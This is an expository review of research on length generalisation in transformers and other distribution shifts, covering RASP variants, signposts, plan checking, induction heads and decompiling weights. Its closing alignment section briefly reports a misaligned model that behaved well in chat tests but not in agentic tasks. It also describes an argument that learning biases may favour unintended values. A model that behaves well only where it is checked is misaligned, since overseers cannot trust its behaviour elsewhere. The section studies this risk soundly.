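C-RASP can't express this method because its vocabulary is fixed, while the number of signposts grows with the tape. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* introduced C*-RASP, which divides the vocabulary into a fixed alphabet and an unlimited set of numbered names. A program can check whether a token is a particular symbol from the fixed alphabet, but not whether it is a particular name, such as c7.

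For names, it has a match test, which checks whether a name at a fixed offset from the current position equals a name at a fixed offset from an earlier one, or differs from it by a fixed amount. A program can combine several such comparisons and count the earlier positions that pass. In the tape example, a match test picks out the log entries for c2. The other operations come from C-RASP with local relations but without periodic relations.

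Kraus and colleagues prove that every computable function has a chain of thought in C*-RASP. An idealised learner for growing vocabularies therefore learns that chain of thought with length generalisation. The learner requires that only the difference between two names' numbers matters to the transformer, as Huang and colleagues required for positions. Random offsets in training can encourage this, as they can for positions.

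The match test helps only when the input or trace contains names. Without a trace, parity and flip-flop over a fixed alphabet are outside C*-RASP too.

### Testing signposts and change logs

Kraus and colleagues trained 25-million-parameter transformers on problems of up to 30 steps or symbols and tested them on problems of up to 60. Signposts clearly improved length generalisation on Boolean formulas. When the task was to track five objects through swaps, models with signposts generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding change logs helped further. Generalisation was weaker when models trained on up to 50 swaps, and only one run with both signposts and change logs generalised. The researchers suspect these models needed more training.

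The most informative test used only two kinds of object, so the same object appeared in several places. The researchers looked for the first error in each trace from the best run for each format. Signposts, which were designed to prevent copying errors, greatly reduced them. On longer problems, incorrect updates became the main error, both with signposts alone and with no signposts. Change logs, which were designed to prevent incorrect updates, kept them rare.

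The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. The researchers selected the three best seeds using validation problems that included the longer lengths, so the figures don't show how often training succeeds. The formats also differed in more than the signposts. With swaps, the signpost models trained mostly on shuffled lists of operations, while the others trained on them in order. With Boolean formulas, the signposts also indicated which parts to combine, and working that out is a large part of reading a formula.

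The researchers then prompted three open-weight language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ordinary numbers as signposts. Accuracy generally improved, especially on longer problems. But without signposts the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they didn't do what the prompt asked, so some of the gain may have come from following the instructions better.

In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any reasoning. Comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" improved accuracy in all three models, but they also marked the lines where a variable changed, so the models could have benefited without counting anything.

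Another approach is to keep the context short. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that summarise their reasoning as they go. In its Sudoku experiments, each segment of reasoning was about as long in testing as in training, while the total length varied by orders of magnitude. The researchers consider this a much simpler problem than length generalisation.

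### Checking plans with unfamiliar objects

The same idea of recording changes explains when a transformer can check a long plan without a chain of thought. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, a model receives an initial state, a list of actions and a goal, and decides whether the plan is valid, meaning that each action is possible when its turn comes and the plan reaches the goal. Longer plans can also involve more objects than any plan seen in training, which is why the researchers needed C*-RASP.

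In the Colors domain, actions add coloured balls to bags or remove them. In the "well-formed" version, a plan may add a colour only if it is absent and remove it only if it is present. Additions and removals therefore alternate, so their counts determine whether the colour is in the bag. The standard version also allows actions that have no effect, such as adding a colour that is already there, so the model has to find the last relevant action, which is the same problem as flip-flop.

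In Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. Whether a light is on depends on whether it and its neighbours have been pressed an odd or even number of times in total, so the task contains parity. A well-formed version uses a different action for each combination of the affected lights' current states. Pressing a corner light affects three lights, so it becomes eight possible actions. Each action's name specifies which lights turn on and which turn off.

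C*-RASP can provably check plans in every well-formed domain and in every "delete-free" domain, where actions only make new facts true. For some domains outside these two classes, no C*-RASP program can check plans.

Small transformers with APE were trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of 101 to 200. In the third domain, Heavy Grippers, a robot moves balls between rooms and has to keep its battery charged.

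| Domain and version | In the class? | Objects | Accuracy on longer plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Grippers, well-formed | yes | increase | high |
| Heavy Grippers, delete-free | yes | increase | high, with a slight decline |
| Colors, well-formed | yes | increase | high |
| Colors, standard | no | increase | falls with length |
| Lights Out, well-formed | yes | fixed | perfect |
| Lights Out, ordinary | no | fixed | chance |

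The pattern was the same when only the number of objects or only the length of the plan increased. For Colors, however, the test with more objects covered only about 13 to 15 objects, so it provides little evidence about large increases. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint using plans longer than those in training.

The Lights Out comparison is good evidence that the formulation matters, because the game is the same in both versions. But whoever writes a well-formed plan must already know which lights are on at every step, so some of the work moves from the checker to the writer. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* reports that 70% of the domains in a 2023 planning competition track, as produced by the standard problem generators, are well-formed from the start. The paper also notes that its results concern checking a plan and don't carry over easily to finding one.

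### Learning chain of thought by gradient descent

These guarantees all rely on an idealised learner. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* instead analyses gradient descent, on tasks where a model has to follow a value through a chain of operations. Here is an example on a clock with the numbers 0 to 5:

x1 = x0 + 2, x2 = x1 + 5, x0 = 3

The model writes x1 = 5 and then x2 = 4, because 5 + 5 = 10, which equals 4 modulo 6. In a harder version, each operation is a permutation, which rearranges all the possible values.

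The model has one layer and no positional encoding. After writing "x1 = 5", it has to attend to that clause for the current value and to "x2 = x1 + 5" for the next operation. It can find both clauses because they contain x1. In the proof, training updates the feed-forward network first, on chains of one operation, and then the attention weights, on chains of two.

Longer chains contain more irrelevant clauses, which dilute attention and limit how far the model generalises. For clock-like operations, the proof shows that training makes attention sharp enough for chains of length up to about d^c, where d is the vocabulary size and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1.

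For permutations, the proof guarantees only a doubling of the length. The researchers attribute this to distractors, meaning irrelevant clauses whose operation happens to give the right value. Attending to a distractor does no harm on short chains, so training sharpens attention less.

In the experiments, one-layer models trained on chains of five operations were nearly perfect on clock chains of up to 160 operations, but generalised much less well on permutations of five values. The number of distractors probably doesn't explain this difference, because a random operation gives the right value at similar rates in both tasks, one time in five for the permutations and one time in six for the six-number clock. The permutation task also has 120 operations to learn, while the clock task has six.

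Recursive self-training can extend the range for permutations. A model that works at one length writes answers for chains twice as long, then trains on those answers. They are almost always right because the model is still accurate at double the length. The paper proves that repeating the process eventually covers chains as long as the supply of variable names allows. In the experiment, training lengths rose from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, and the final model performed about as well as the clock model on chains of up to 160, four times the last training length.

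Earlier proofs about gradient descent with chain of thought covered only tasks inside TC0. Following a value through arbitrary permutations of five or more values is outside TC0, unless TC0 equals NC1. This seems to conflict with the limit of Kraus and colleagues, but the assumptions differ:

| | TC0 limit | Signpost theorem | Gradient-descent proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | fixed | unlimited signposts | grows with the model |
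| Unique names | none beyond the fixed vocabulary | one per cell | one per step |
| Learner | idealised | idealised | gradient descent, in stages |
| Trainable attention weights | all | all | 2 of 25 blocks |
| Lengths covered | all | all | up to the number of names |

The difference comes from the unique names. No variable appears twice in a chain, so each name marks one place in it, and a fixed vocabulary limits the chain's length to the number of available names.

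Kraus and colleagues point out that a real model has a limited context window, so a window of N tokens needs only N/2 signposts. It is harder in practice to decide what the signposts should label. A Turing machine has cells, but for many real problems it isn't obvious what the equivalent is, or which changes a trace should record.

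## Evidence from pretrained models and from programs recovered from weights

Most of the theories and experiments so far concern transformers trained from scratch on a single task. A pretrained language model is much larger and has learned from billions of tokens of varied text, so it may have abilities and biases that a small model never acquires.

In 2022, Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning pretrained models did not produce length generalisation on parity, even in their largest models. When they instead put a few solved examples with a scratchpad in the prompt, the models followed the same pattern on longer problems and did far better, and the benefit grew with model size. Fine-tuning a model to use such prompts had mixed results. Pretraining had apparently given these models some ability to continue a procedure for more steps than the examples showed. The models are now old, and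 later work has found many tasks on which long traces fail.

### Retrieval and copying after pretraining

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (*Born a Transformer*, 2025) chose ten tasks according to whether C-RASP with periodic and local relations can express them. In the six retrieval tasks, a model reads a string followed by a query token, and returns the token just left or just right of that token in the string. In the four copying tasks, it writes the string forwards or backwards. The retrieval examples below use the string "c a d b a e".

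| Task | Example | In C-RASP? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of the only occurrence | query d: left a, right b | yes |
| Neighbour of the first occurrence | query a: left c, right d | yes |
| Neighbour of the last occurrence | query a: left b, right e | no |
| Copy distinct tokens | c a d b → c a d b, or b d a c | yes |
| Copy repeated tokens | a b a c → a b a c, or c a b a | no |

A program can recognise a first occurrence as soon as it reads the token, because the count of earlier copies is zero. It can't recognise a last occurrence this way, because a causal model can't attend to later tokens. However, each leftward or backward task is in C-RASP exactly when its rightward or forward counterpart is.

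The researchers tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion. Each prompt contained five examples, and the strings had 10 to 50 characters. The results did not match the table. Every model did better on rightward tasks than on leftward ones, and better on forward tasks than on backward ones. This held even when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" were not the cause. The models copied repeated tokens forwards almost perfectly, although that task is outside the class. They did badly at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, which is inside it.

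The theory concerns inputs longer than those in training, and 50 characters is short for a language model, so these results don't contradict it. Retrieval scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so some errors may come from prompts that didn't make the task clear.

### Where long copies go wrong

Veitsman and colleagues next had the models copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of Lorem Ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text, with the words shuffled and some sentences repeated. Even the smaller models had copied passages of similar length from recent research papers without a mistake, but they made occasional errors on the Lorem Ipsum.

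Almost all of these errors began at an ambiguous token, meaning one followed by different tokens at different places in the paragraph. In one case the text should have ended at "tempora magnam", but "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier. The model wrote "velit" and then repeated a whole phrase. The RASP-L copying program makes the same kind of mistake on "a b a c".

About 44% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous. They probably made up a larger share of the text, because a frequent token has more chances to be followed by different tokens. Chance could therefore explain why some errors began at ambiguous tokens, but probably not why nearly all of them did. Research papers also contain ambiguous tokens, such as "the", so the perfect copies suggest that the meaning of a text usually helps the model pick the right continuation.

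The difference between forwards and backwards also appeared in a practical task. Given a list of 10 to 25 software changes, the Llama models listed them in the original order almost perfectly but did worse in reverse order. The Qwen models could not do this task at all.

### What fine-tuning changes

To separate the effects of pretraining from those of the architecture, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on each task. Training strings had up to 100 tokens and test strings had 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed perfect on all six tasks inside the class and fell on all four outside it. Fine-tuning largely removed the gap between left and right, so the gap had come from pretraining.

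The researchers conclude that pretraining does not overcome the architecture's limits on length generalisation. One model of this size is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Fine-tuning on 45,000 to 100,000 examples of one narrow task may also have overwritten useful abilities from pretraining. Like the earlier failures at two or three times the training length, these four failures are consistent with the theory but not implied by it.

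GPT-2 uses absolute positional encodings, whereas many newer models use RoPE. The researchers found the same division between tasks in small RoPE transformers trained from scratch, although models trained directly on copying distinct tokens did not generalise perfectly. The researchers got perfect copies by training a model on retrieval instead and applying it repeatedly.

The fine-tuning results also bear on the dispute over induction, because some of Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers generalised on the same task, returning the token after the last occurrence of the query token. Veitsman and colleagues put every occurrence of the query token in the first half of the test string, so the model had to look back at least about 50 places, and its accuracy fell. This supports the suspicion that the small transformers' success depended on the short distances in their strings, but it doesn't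 settle the dispute, because the successful ones used relative encodings.

### Induction and anti-induction heads

Two kinds of attention head explain the difference between forward and backward copying. Suppose the string is "c a d b" and the current token is "a". At each position, an earlier head has stored the preceding token.

- An induction head looks for the position where the stored token is "a". That position holds "d", so the head returns "d", the token to the right of "a".
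- An anti-induction head looks for the position that holds "a" itself. The stored token there is "c", so the head returns "c", the token to the left.

Veitsman and colleagues disabled induction heads and anti-induction heads separately. Without induction heads, models could no longer copy distinct tokens forwards, but backward copying hardly changed. Disabling anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. In the fine-tuned models, disabling the relevant heads cut accuracy to zero, and disabling the other kind had no effect.

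Before fine-tuning, the induction heads were stronger than the anti-induction heads. Training on forward copying strengthened them further, and training on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. The disabling experiment is good evidence that models use these heads to copy. The researchers suspect that induction heads are stronger because predicting what follows a repeated word is useful in ordinary text, but they did not examine the pretraining data.

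### Length generalisation from a related task

Pretraining mixes many tasks, and a model may see some of them at much greater lengths than others. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) tests whether length generalisation can transfer between tasks in such a mixture. In each of three groups of synthetic tasks, the researchers trained the same transformer on a main task with short inputs and a related auxiliary task with longer ones. The model then generalised on the main task up to the length of the auxiliary task.

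This transfer fits the idea that transformers favour short programs. A program that uses one routine for both tasks is likely to be shorter than one with a separate routine for each, and the shared routine has to work at the longer length. The transfer also makes pretrained models harder to predict, because the lengths a model can handle on one task can depend on other tasks in its training data. A prediction based only on the longest example of the main task would underestimate how far the model generalises.

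### Five language models and seven theories

Altabaa and colleagues gave most of the tasks from their comparison of seven theories to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They switched off step-by-step reasoning because the theories concern a single pass through the network. Each prompt defined the task and gave three solved examples of size 12, and the test problems ranged in size from 8 to 128. A task passed if any model scored at least 90% at size 128, after the correction for guessing.

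The language models passed only two of the 17 tasks: detecting a symbol and checking whether an edge is in a graph. Small transformers had failed the edge task when trained with labels on only the final answer. However, they could do majority and return the symbol at a given position, which the language models managed only on short inputs.

| Forecast | Correct out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Always predict "hard" | 15 |
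| C-RASP | 12 |
| Star-free | 11 |
| AC0 | 8 |
| BAPO | 8 |
| TC0 | 4 |
| MPC | 4 |

Sensitivity is missing from the table because it covers only a few of the tasks. Every other theory scored below constant pessimism, so the results don't support using any of them to make forecasts about language models. The results are also a poor test of the theories, because the lengths in the training data are unknown and the models had to return their answers in an exact format. For a bracket string of size 128, they had to return 257 separate lists of legal next symbols.

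With reasoning on at medium effort, GPT-5 failed at size 128 only on the bracket tasks, binary addition, and checking whether three given positions all hold a 1. The researchers attribute the bracket failures to the answer format. On the addition task, GPT-5 used up its token allowance in 3% to 25% of cases, depending on how the numbers were written, but excluding those cases would not have changed any grade.

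The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, and the newest of the five models, GPT-5.4 mini, dates from March 2026. Their scores apply to those models under these conditions and do not establish the limits of what language models can do at the end of 2026.

### Turning weights into a program

Accuracy on longer inputs doesn't show how a network gets its answers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* looks for short programs in the weights of small GPT-2-style transformers, in three steps:

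1. **Translation.** Each route that information can take through the network becomes part of a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that uses softmax attention.
2. **Pruning.** The method removes parts of the program or replaces them with constants wherever this barely changes the network's predictions.
3. **Simplification.** Where possible, it swaps the remaining learned matrices for simple named operations, such as "key equals query".

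The method also makes layer normalisation divide by a constant, and the translation is exact only if this makes no difference.

Before pruning, the recovered program can be enormous. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines, which compute each symbol's share of the input, turn the shares into scores, and output the symbol with the highest score.

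The program for brackets nested at most four deep is also short. It averages over the whole input to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start tokens, and then applies these rules:

- Another bracket may open if openings minus closings is less than 4 times the number of start tokens.
- A bracket may close if there are more openings than closings.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

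The start token again lets the network turn averages back into counts, so the same rules work on longer inputs. The paper also proves that D-RASP programs that don't use positions, and that have certain limits on their numbers, compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs.

### How often the method recovers a program

The method succeeds if a pruned program matches the network's predictions at every position that counts in training, on at least 90% of inputs. The researchers trained networks on lengths up to 50 and compared them with the programs on lengths up to 150. For each task, they tried many settings and kept the network that generalised best.

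| Tasks | Network generalised? | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithmic (parity, addition, copying repeated tokens) | no | 0 of 3 |
| Regular languages | yes | 9 of 14 |
| Regular languages | no | 0 of 3 |

The link is weaker when only the random seed changes. The next table covers ten runs for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. A run counts as generalising if it scored above 90% on lengths 101 to 150.

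| Task | Runs that generalised | Runs with a program | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, distinct tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy backwards, distinct tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated pair of neighbours | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority problems | 0 | 2 | 2 |

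At least three runs generalised without yielding a program, and at least three yielded a program without generalising. A short program that this method can detect in the weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the length test. The networks that solved the majority task all yielded the same program, which is some reassurance that the method isn't producing an arbitrary program for each network.

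On average, the final programs matched their networks on 95% of inputs. But the 90% threshold is rather loose for testing length generalisation. If test lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 150, a program could disagree with the network on every string longer than 135 and still pass. Calling the programs "readable" also needs some qualification, because the method replaced only 34% of select operations and 19% of feed-forward operations with named ones, and a person has to interpret the rest from tables of numbers.

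### What the failed cases contain

For most networks that failed on longer inputs, replacing layer normalisation with a constant changed their behaviour too much. Keeping the original layer normalisation helped little, because most of these networks were still densely connected after pruning.

One possible reason is that a program must reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and mistakes on long inputs may follow no simple rule. The researchers checked this with six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. They repeated the first pruning stage but required a match only up to length 50. Three of the six networks could then be simplified, but the other three could not, even though their answers at those lengths were almost all correct. So some networks with nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths seem to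 have learned something much more complicated than the short program for the task.

Snapshots from one training run on copying distinct tokens show how little the training accuracy reveals:

| Training steps | Lengths up to 50 | Lengths 101–150 | Layer normalisation replaceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 92.5% | 0.4% | no |
| 1,300 | 99.4% | 50.8% | no |
| 1,400 | 99.9% | 81.0% | no |
| End of training | 100% | 99.1% | yes |

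Between step 1,300 and the end of training, accuracy at the training lengths rose by 0.6 points, while accuracy on the longest strings nearly doubled. The network became simple enough to decompile only at the end.

Decompilation can also cast doubt on a perfect score. One network was 100% accurate up to length 150 on the regular language that resembles flip-flop, even though no C-RASP program exists for that language and Huang and colleagues' models had failed on it. Decompilation recovered no program from the network. The researchers suspect that their test strings were too easy, because they were random and none were designed to be hard.

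That is not a clear success for the method, because a failure to decompile is not a reliable warning. The other four languages on which networks generalised but decompilation failed all have C-RASP programs. One of them is brackets nested at most three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A recovered program is therefore much more informative than a failure to find one. It gives a specific account of the computation, which researchers can check on inputs that random tests rarely include.

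The researchers doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, because its training data are so varied, but they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Copying is the best candidate so far. The program the method recovered for copying distinct tokens uses the same two steps as the induction heads that Veitsman and colleagues disabled in pretrained models.

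## Whether the results carry over to other distribution shifts

Length is an unusually easy distribution shift to study. Inputs vary along one ordered axis, so researchers can say how far a test lies beyond the training data. A rule fixes the right answer for every input, and a computer can generate and mark as many test strings as anyone wants. For many tasks, researchers also know a short program that works at every length, which gives them a basis for predictions. Other shifts keep only some of these features:

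| Shift | One ordered axis? | Rule for every right answer? | Unlimited cheap tests? | Short program known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer strings | yes | yes | yes | often |
| More objects in a plan | yes | yes | yes | often |
| More objects in a picture | yes | partly | partly | no |
| New combinations of known operations | no | in synthetic tasks | in synthetic tasks | often |
| Unseen region of Boolean inputs | no | yes | yes | often |
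| Harder benchmark problems | only an estimated one | usually | no | rarely |
| New situations that test a value, such as honesty | no | no | no | no |

The second row covers the plan-checking experiments, where longer plans could also involve more objects. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) uses "length generalisation" to mean generating images with more objects than any training image. Images can still be ordered by their number of objects, but a correct picture is harder to define than a correct sum.

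Even for strings, the number of symbols can be the wrong measure of a problem's scale. "1 + 1234" is a shorter string than "123 + 123", but it has more columns to add. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish the scale of a problem from the format it is written in.

### From low to high dimension

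In their account, every input starts as a hidden list of values, which a format then turns into text. For addition, each entry in the list is the pair of digits in one column, so an n-digit sum has n entries. The test lists are longer than the training lists. The extra entries never varied in training, so the training data contain no information about their effect. The same description fits any shift where something constant in training varies in testing.

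Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that no learner can handle every such shift without prior knowledge. If two rules agree on all the low-dimensional inputs, and all wrong answers count equally, then the rules have the same average error over all possible targets that match them on those inputs. Neither rule is therefore a better guess, and more low-dimensional training data can't distinguish them.

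Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. The training data show that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit these data, exactly 19¹⁵ give each possible answer for 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, but the data alone don't favour that guess. Experience with earlier problems can't justify it either, because applying that experience to a new problem is itself a generalisation.

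A simplified version of an example from Chen, Yang and colleagues shows what has to come from prior knowledge. Suppose the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂, where each variable is +1 or −1, but x₂ is always +1 in training. The linear model 4x₁ + 3, which ignores x₂, fits the training data perfectly but is wrong by 6 when x₂ is −1. Now suppose the model can use only multiples of 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. The only multiple that fits the training data is 5 times this expression, which is the correct rule. This works because the designer built in the ratio 4:3, which could not be learned from the training data.

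Positional encodings also supply prior knowledge. For a simplified attention model whose scores depend only on positions, the paper proves that gradient descent with absolute encodings never learns to use positions beyond the training length. With relative encodings, it succeeds exactly when every distance that matters for the target also occurs in the short inputs. The researchers then designed an encoding that compares tokens by their distances from landmarks such as the plus sign. Transformers trained on four-digit addition with this encoding could also add five-digit numbers, while those with a standard relative encoding could not, although one extra digit is a very short extrapolation.

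The theorem applies only if training contains no high-dimensional examples. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that having a few is fundamentally different from having none. A model trained only on three-digit sums may learn to ignore every later digit, and a handful of five-digit sums would rule that out. They cite earlier work in which a tiny share of long sequences greatly improved length generalisation.

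### The min-degree interpolator

If more than one rule fits the training data, a useful theory has to predict which one a network will pick. For Boolean functions, Abbe and colleagues propose that it will pick the min-degree interpolator. With bits coded as +1 and −1, every function of the bits is a polynomial, a sum of terms such as x₀ or x₀x₁, each with a coefficient. The degree of a term is the number of bits it multiplies. Among all the polynomials that fit the training data, the min-degree interpolator has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the highest-degree terms, then the smallest on the next highest, and so on.

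For example, suppose the target is the product x₀x₁, which is the parity of two bits, and the two bits are never both −1 in training. A polynomial of degree 1 then fits just as well:

| x₀ | x₁ | In training? | Target x₀x₁ | Min-degree x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −3 |

Abbe and colleagues trained an encoder-only transformer (in which every position can attend to every other) on this task. They added 13 irrelevant bits to each string, and the model learned a function very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1. They prove that some simpler networks have the same bias, but the evidence for transformers is experimental.

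The example is also a small case of length generalisation, if length means the number of −1s, because training strings have at most one and the unseen string has two. In general, if training strings have at most r entries equal to −1, a polynomial of degree at most r fits parity perfectly on the training data. The paper proves that the min-degree interpolator for the parity of k bits then has a mean squared error above the square of the binomial coefficient "k − 1 choose r". For 15 bits and r = 10, the error is more than a million, whereas always answering 0 would give an error of 1.

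The same method also makes predictions for shifts that don't involve length. Suppose a network learns to compute the majority vote of three voters from data in which the first two never both vote no. The min-degree rule predicts that if the first two both vote no and the third votes yes, the network will answer "yes", even though the majority voted no.

The bias can also be useful. A network without attention learned the parity of 30 bits when training started with strings containing few −1s and then allowed more in stages. With ordinary training, it failed even with 100,000 examples.

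### A case that polynomial degree gets wrong

Zhou and colleagues compared the two notions of simplicity on a task where they conflict. The task was to determine whether all 20 bits in a string were 1. In training, each string was either all 1s or had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the tests, any 0 was among those last five.

The min-degree interpolator does not depend on bits that never change in training, so it would output "yes" for every test string and be right only half the time. The trained transformer was right every time. A one-line RASP-L program that searches the whole input for a 0 explains the transformer's accuracy. Restricting the search to the first 15 positions would lengthen the program without improving its fit to the training data.

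Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because every bit in the string matters to the answer. They trained transformers on the parity of four bits with one bit fixed at +1. When the string contained only those four bits, the transformer almost recovered the true function. When they added a few irrelevant bits, it learned the lower-degree substitute.

The bias towards low degree also depends on the attention mask. With causal attention and no positional encoding, it disappeared for some placements of the bits. When the target was the product of the first two bits of a 16-bit string, the network put a weight of 0.55 on the true product if the first bit was fixed, and about zero if the second was.

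So polynomial degree predicts some transformers well and others badly, even on functions of two bits. Ebtekar and colleagues say that low degree is a reasonable general heuristic but does terribly on functions that are simple in another sense, such as rounding a number down to the nearest ten. Program length did better on the one task designed to distinguish the two measures, but one task is weak evidence for applying it to very different shifts.

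### New combinations of known parts

In the two-bit example, the unseen string combines known parts in a new way, because each bit was sometimes −1 in training but the two were never −1 together. Experiments on compositional generalisation usually combine operations instead of bits. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), operation F1 shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. F1 turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 then turns NCCY into CCYN.

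The paper ranks tests by how much in them is new. A test can use the same transformations as training, new combinations of them, combinations that include some unfamiliar transformations, or only unfamiliar ones. This ranking is rough and doesn't measure how far a test is from training, whereas a length test can be described as, for example, twice the training length.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that unseen combinations can differ from the training data by an unknown amount, which makes successes hard to interpret. It concludes that many positive results for models that answer directly may be artefacts of how the benchmarks were built. For example, "add 2, then add 3" and "add 3, then add 2" are different sequences of operations but the same function, so a model that has seen the first has nothing new to learn for the second.

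Failures can be misleading too, as they were for small transformers on edge existence. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, studied small GPT-2-like models that had to combine two facts to answer a question. The models could do this with facts that had appeared in combinations during training, but not with facts they had seen only singly. Earlier work had identified the circuit that combines the facts. Venuto and Venuto changed the training format so that single facts appeared in a position that suited the circuit's second lookup. With the same architecture, the models then combined facts they had seen only singly.

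Index hints had a similar effect on addition, where changing the format removed an obstacle that had looked like a limit of the architecture. In both cases, the researchers needed a fairly exact idea of the computation they wanted the model to perform. That is realistic for two-fact questions, but much less so for most of what a language model does.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Difficulty looks more like length, because problems can be ranked by it, but the ranking is an estimate. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels using item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers. Language models trained at one level did worse as the gap between training and test levels grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier. A difficulty level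 is also a less exact measure than length, because two questions at the same level can be hard for unrelated reasons.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the easiest of five difficulty levels scored 97.5% at that level and 32.5% at the hardest. Harder problems lower any model's score, so the drop alone doesn't show a failure to generalise. Models trained on the two hardest levels did better than this model at every level, which is better evidence. This result conflicts with the first paper's finding that hard training data transfer poorly to easy questions.

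Training on easy problems can still help. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained language models on 802 easier planning problems, and nearly every training method improved their results on harder ones. When the tests presented the same procedures in a different representation, the gain was close to zero or negative. The easy-to-hard shift is partly a shift in length, since one of the paper's examples is training on three-step plans and testing on five-step ones. Changing the representation is not a shift in length, and these models handled it worse.

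### Why alignment proposals depend on generalisation

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Many proposals for it train a model in situations where people can check its behaviour and rely on that behaviour continuing where they can't. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says that developers reinforce good behaviour in training and hope that the model's tendencies after release will be equally good. It cites an experiment in which training a misaligned model on human feedback made it behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

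Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, turn the assumption into a mathematical problem. They replace a single training objective with many requirements, each with its own measure of loss, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs, and another to avoid rare hazards. They ask whether a system trained on some of the requirements also meets the others.

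They prove how much testing is enough to measure the gap between the system's performance on the training requirements and its performance on the whole population of requirements. To estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs 3,506 freshly drawn requirements and about 70,000 examples. The guarantee holds however the system works inside.

However, the testers must be able to draw requirements at random from the full population and check each one. A requirement that nobody can check has probability zero in their sample, just as a string of 51 symbols does when the data stop at 50. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when a system will generalise to unseen requirements. They describe formal mathematics as an exception, because a sound proof checker can verify exactly what the user wants.

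### What length theory could contribute

Researchers can use length generalisation to study this gap in a setting where they know the right answers. Even complete, error-free checking inside the training range proves nothing about behaviour outside it. For some classes of program, no algorithm can compute how long the training strings must be to guarantee generalisation.

This argument is sound, and it shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. But it applies equally to every kind of learning, including the many cases where networks generalise well, so it gives no reason to expect bad behaviour. Whether a network behaves well outside training depends on the inductive bias.

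Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that the bias could favour the wrong solution. They use a result from Bayesian statistics in which a solution's cost after n training examples is approximately

n × (average loss) + λ × ln n

where λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose the intended solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than an unintended one, but a λ that is 10 higher. Bayesian learning then favours the unintended solution until there are about 9,100 examples. If both fit the data equally well, it favours the simpler one however many examples there are.

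The paper acknowledges that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the solutions that Bayesian learning favours. It is also unclear whether good values are more complex than bad ones in the relevant sense. Researchers have measured the learning bias for length generalisation, but nobody has comparable measurements for honesty. In the length work, the bias favours majority over parity, and changing the encoding or scratchpad can reverse the outcome on some tasks.

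The theories are also attractive because they make predictions before training. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that most explanations of failures outside the training distribution are stories told afterwards, "rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted failure in advance". It calls for the simplest toy settings in which such a failure is the most probable result. Parity on longer strings is a reasonable candidate.

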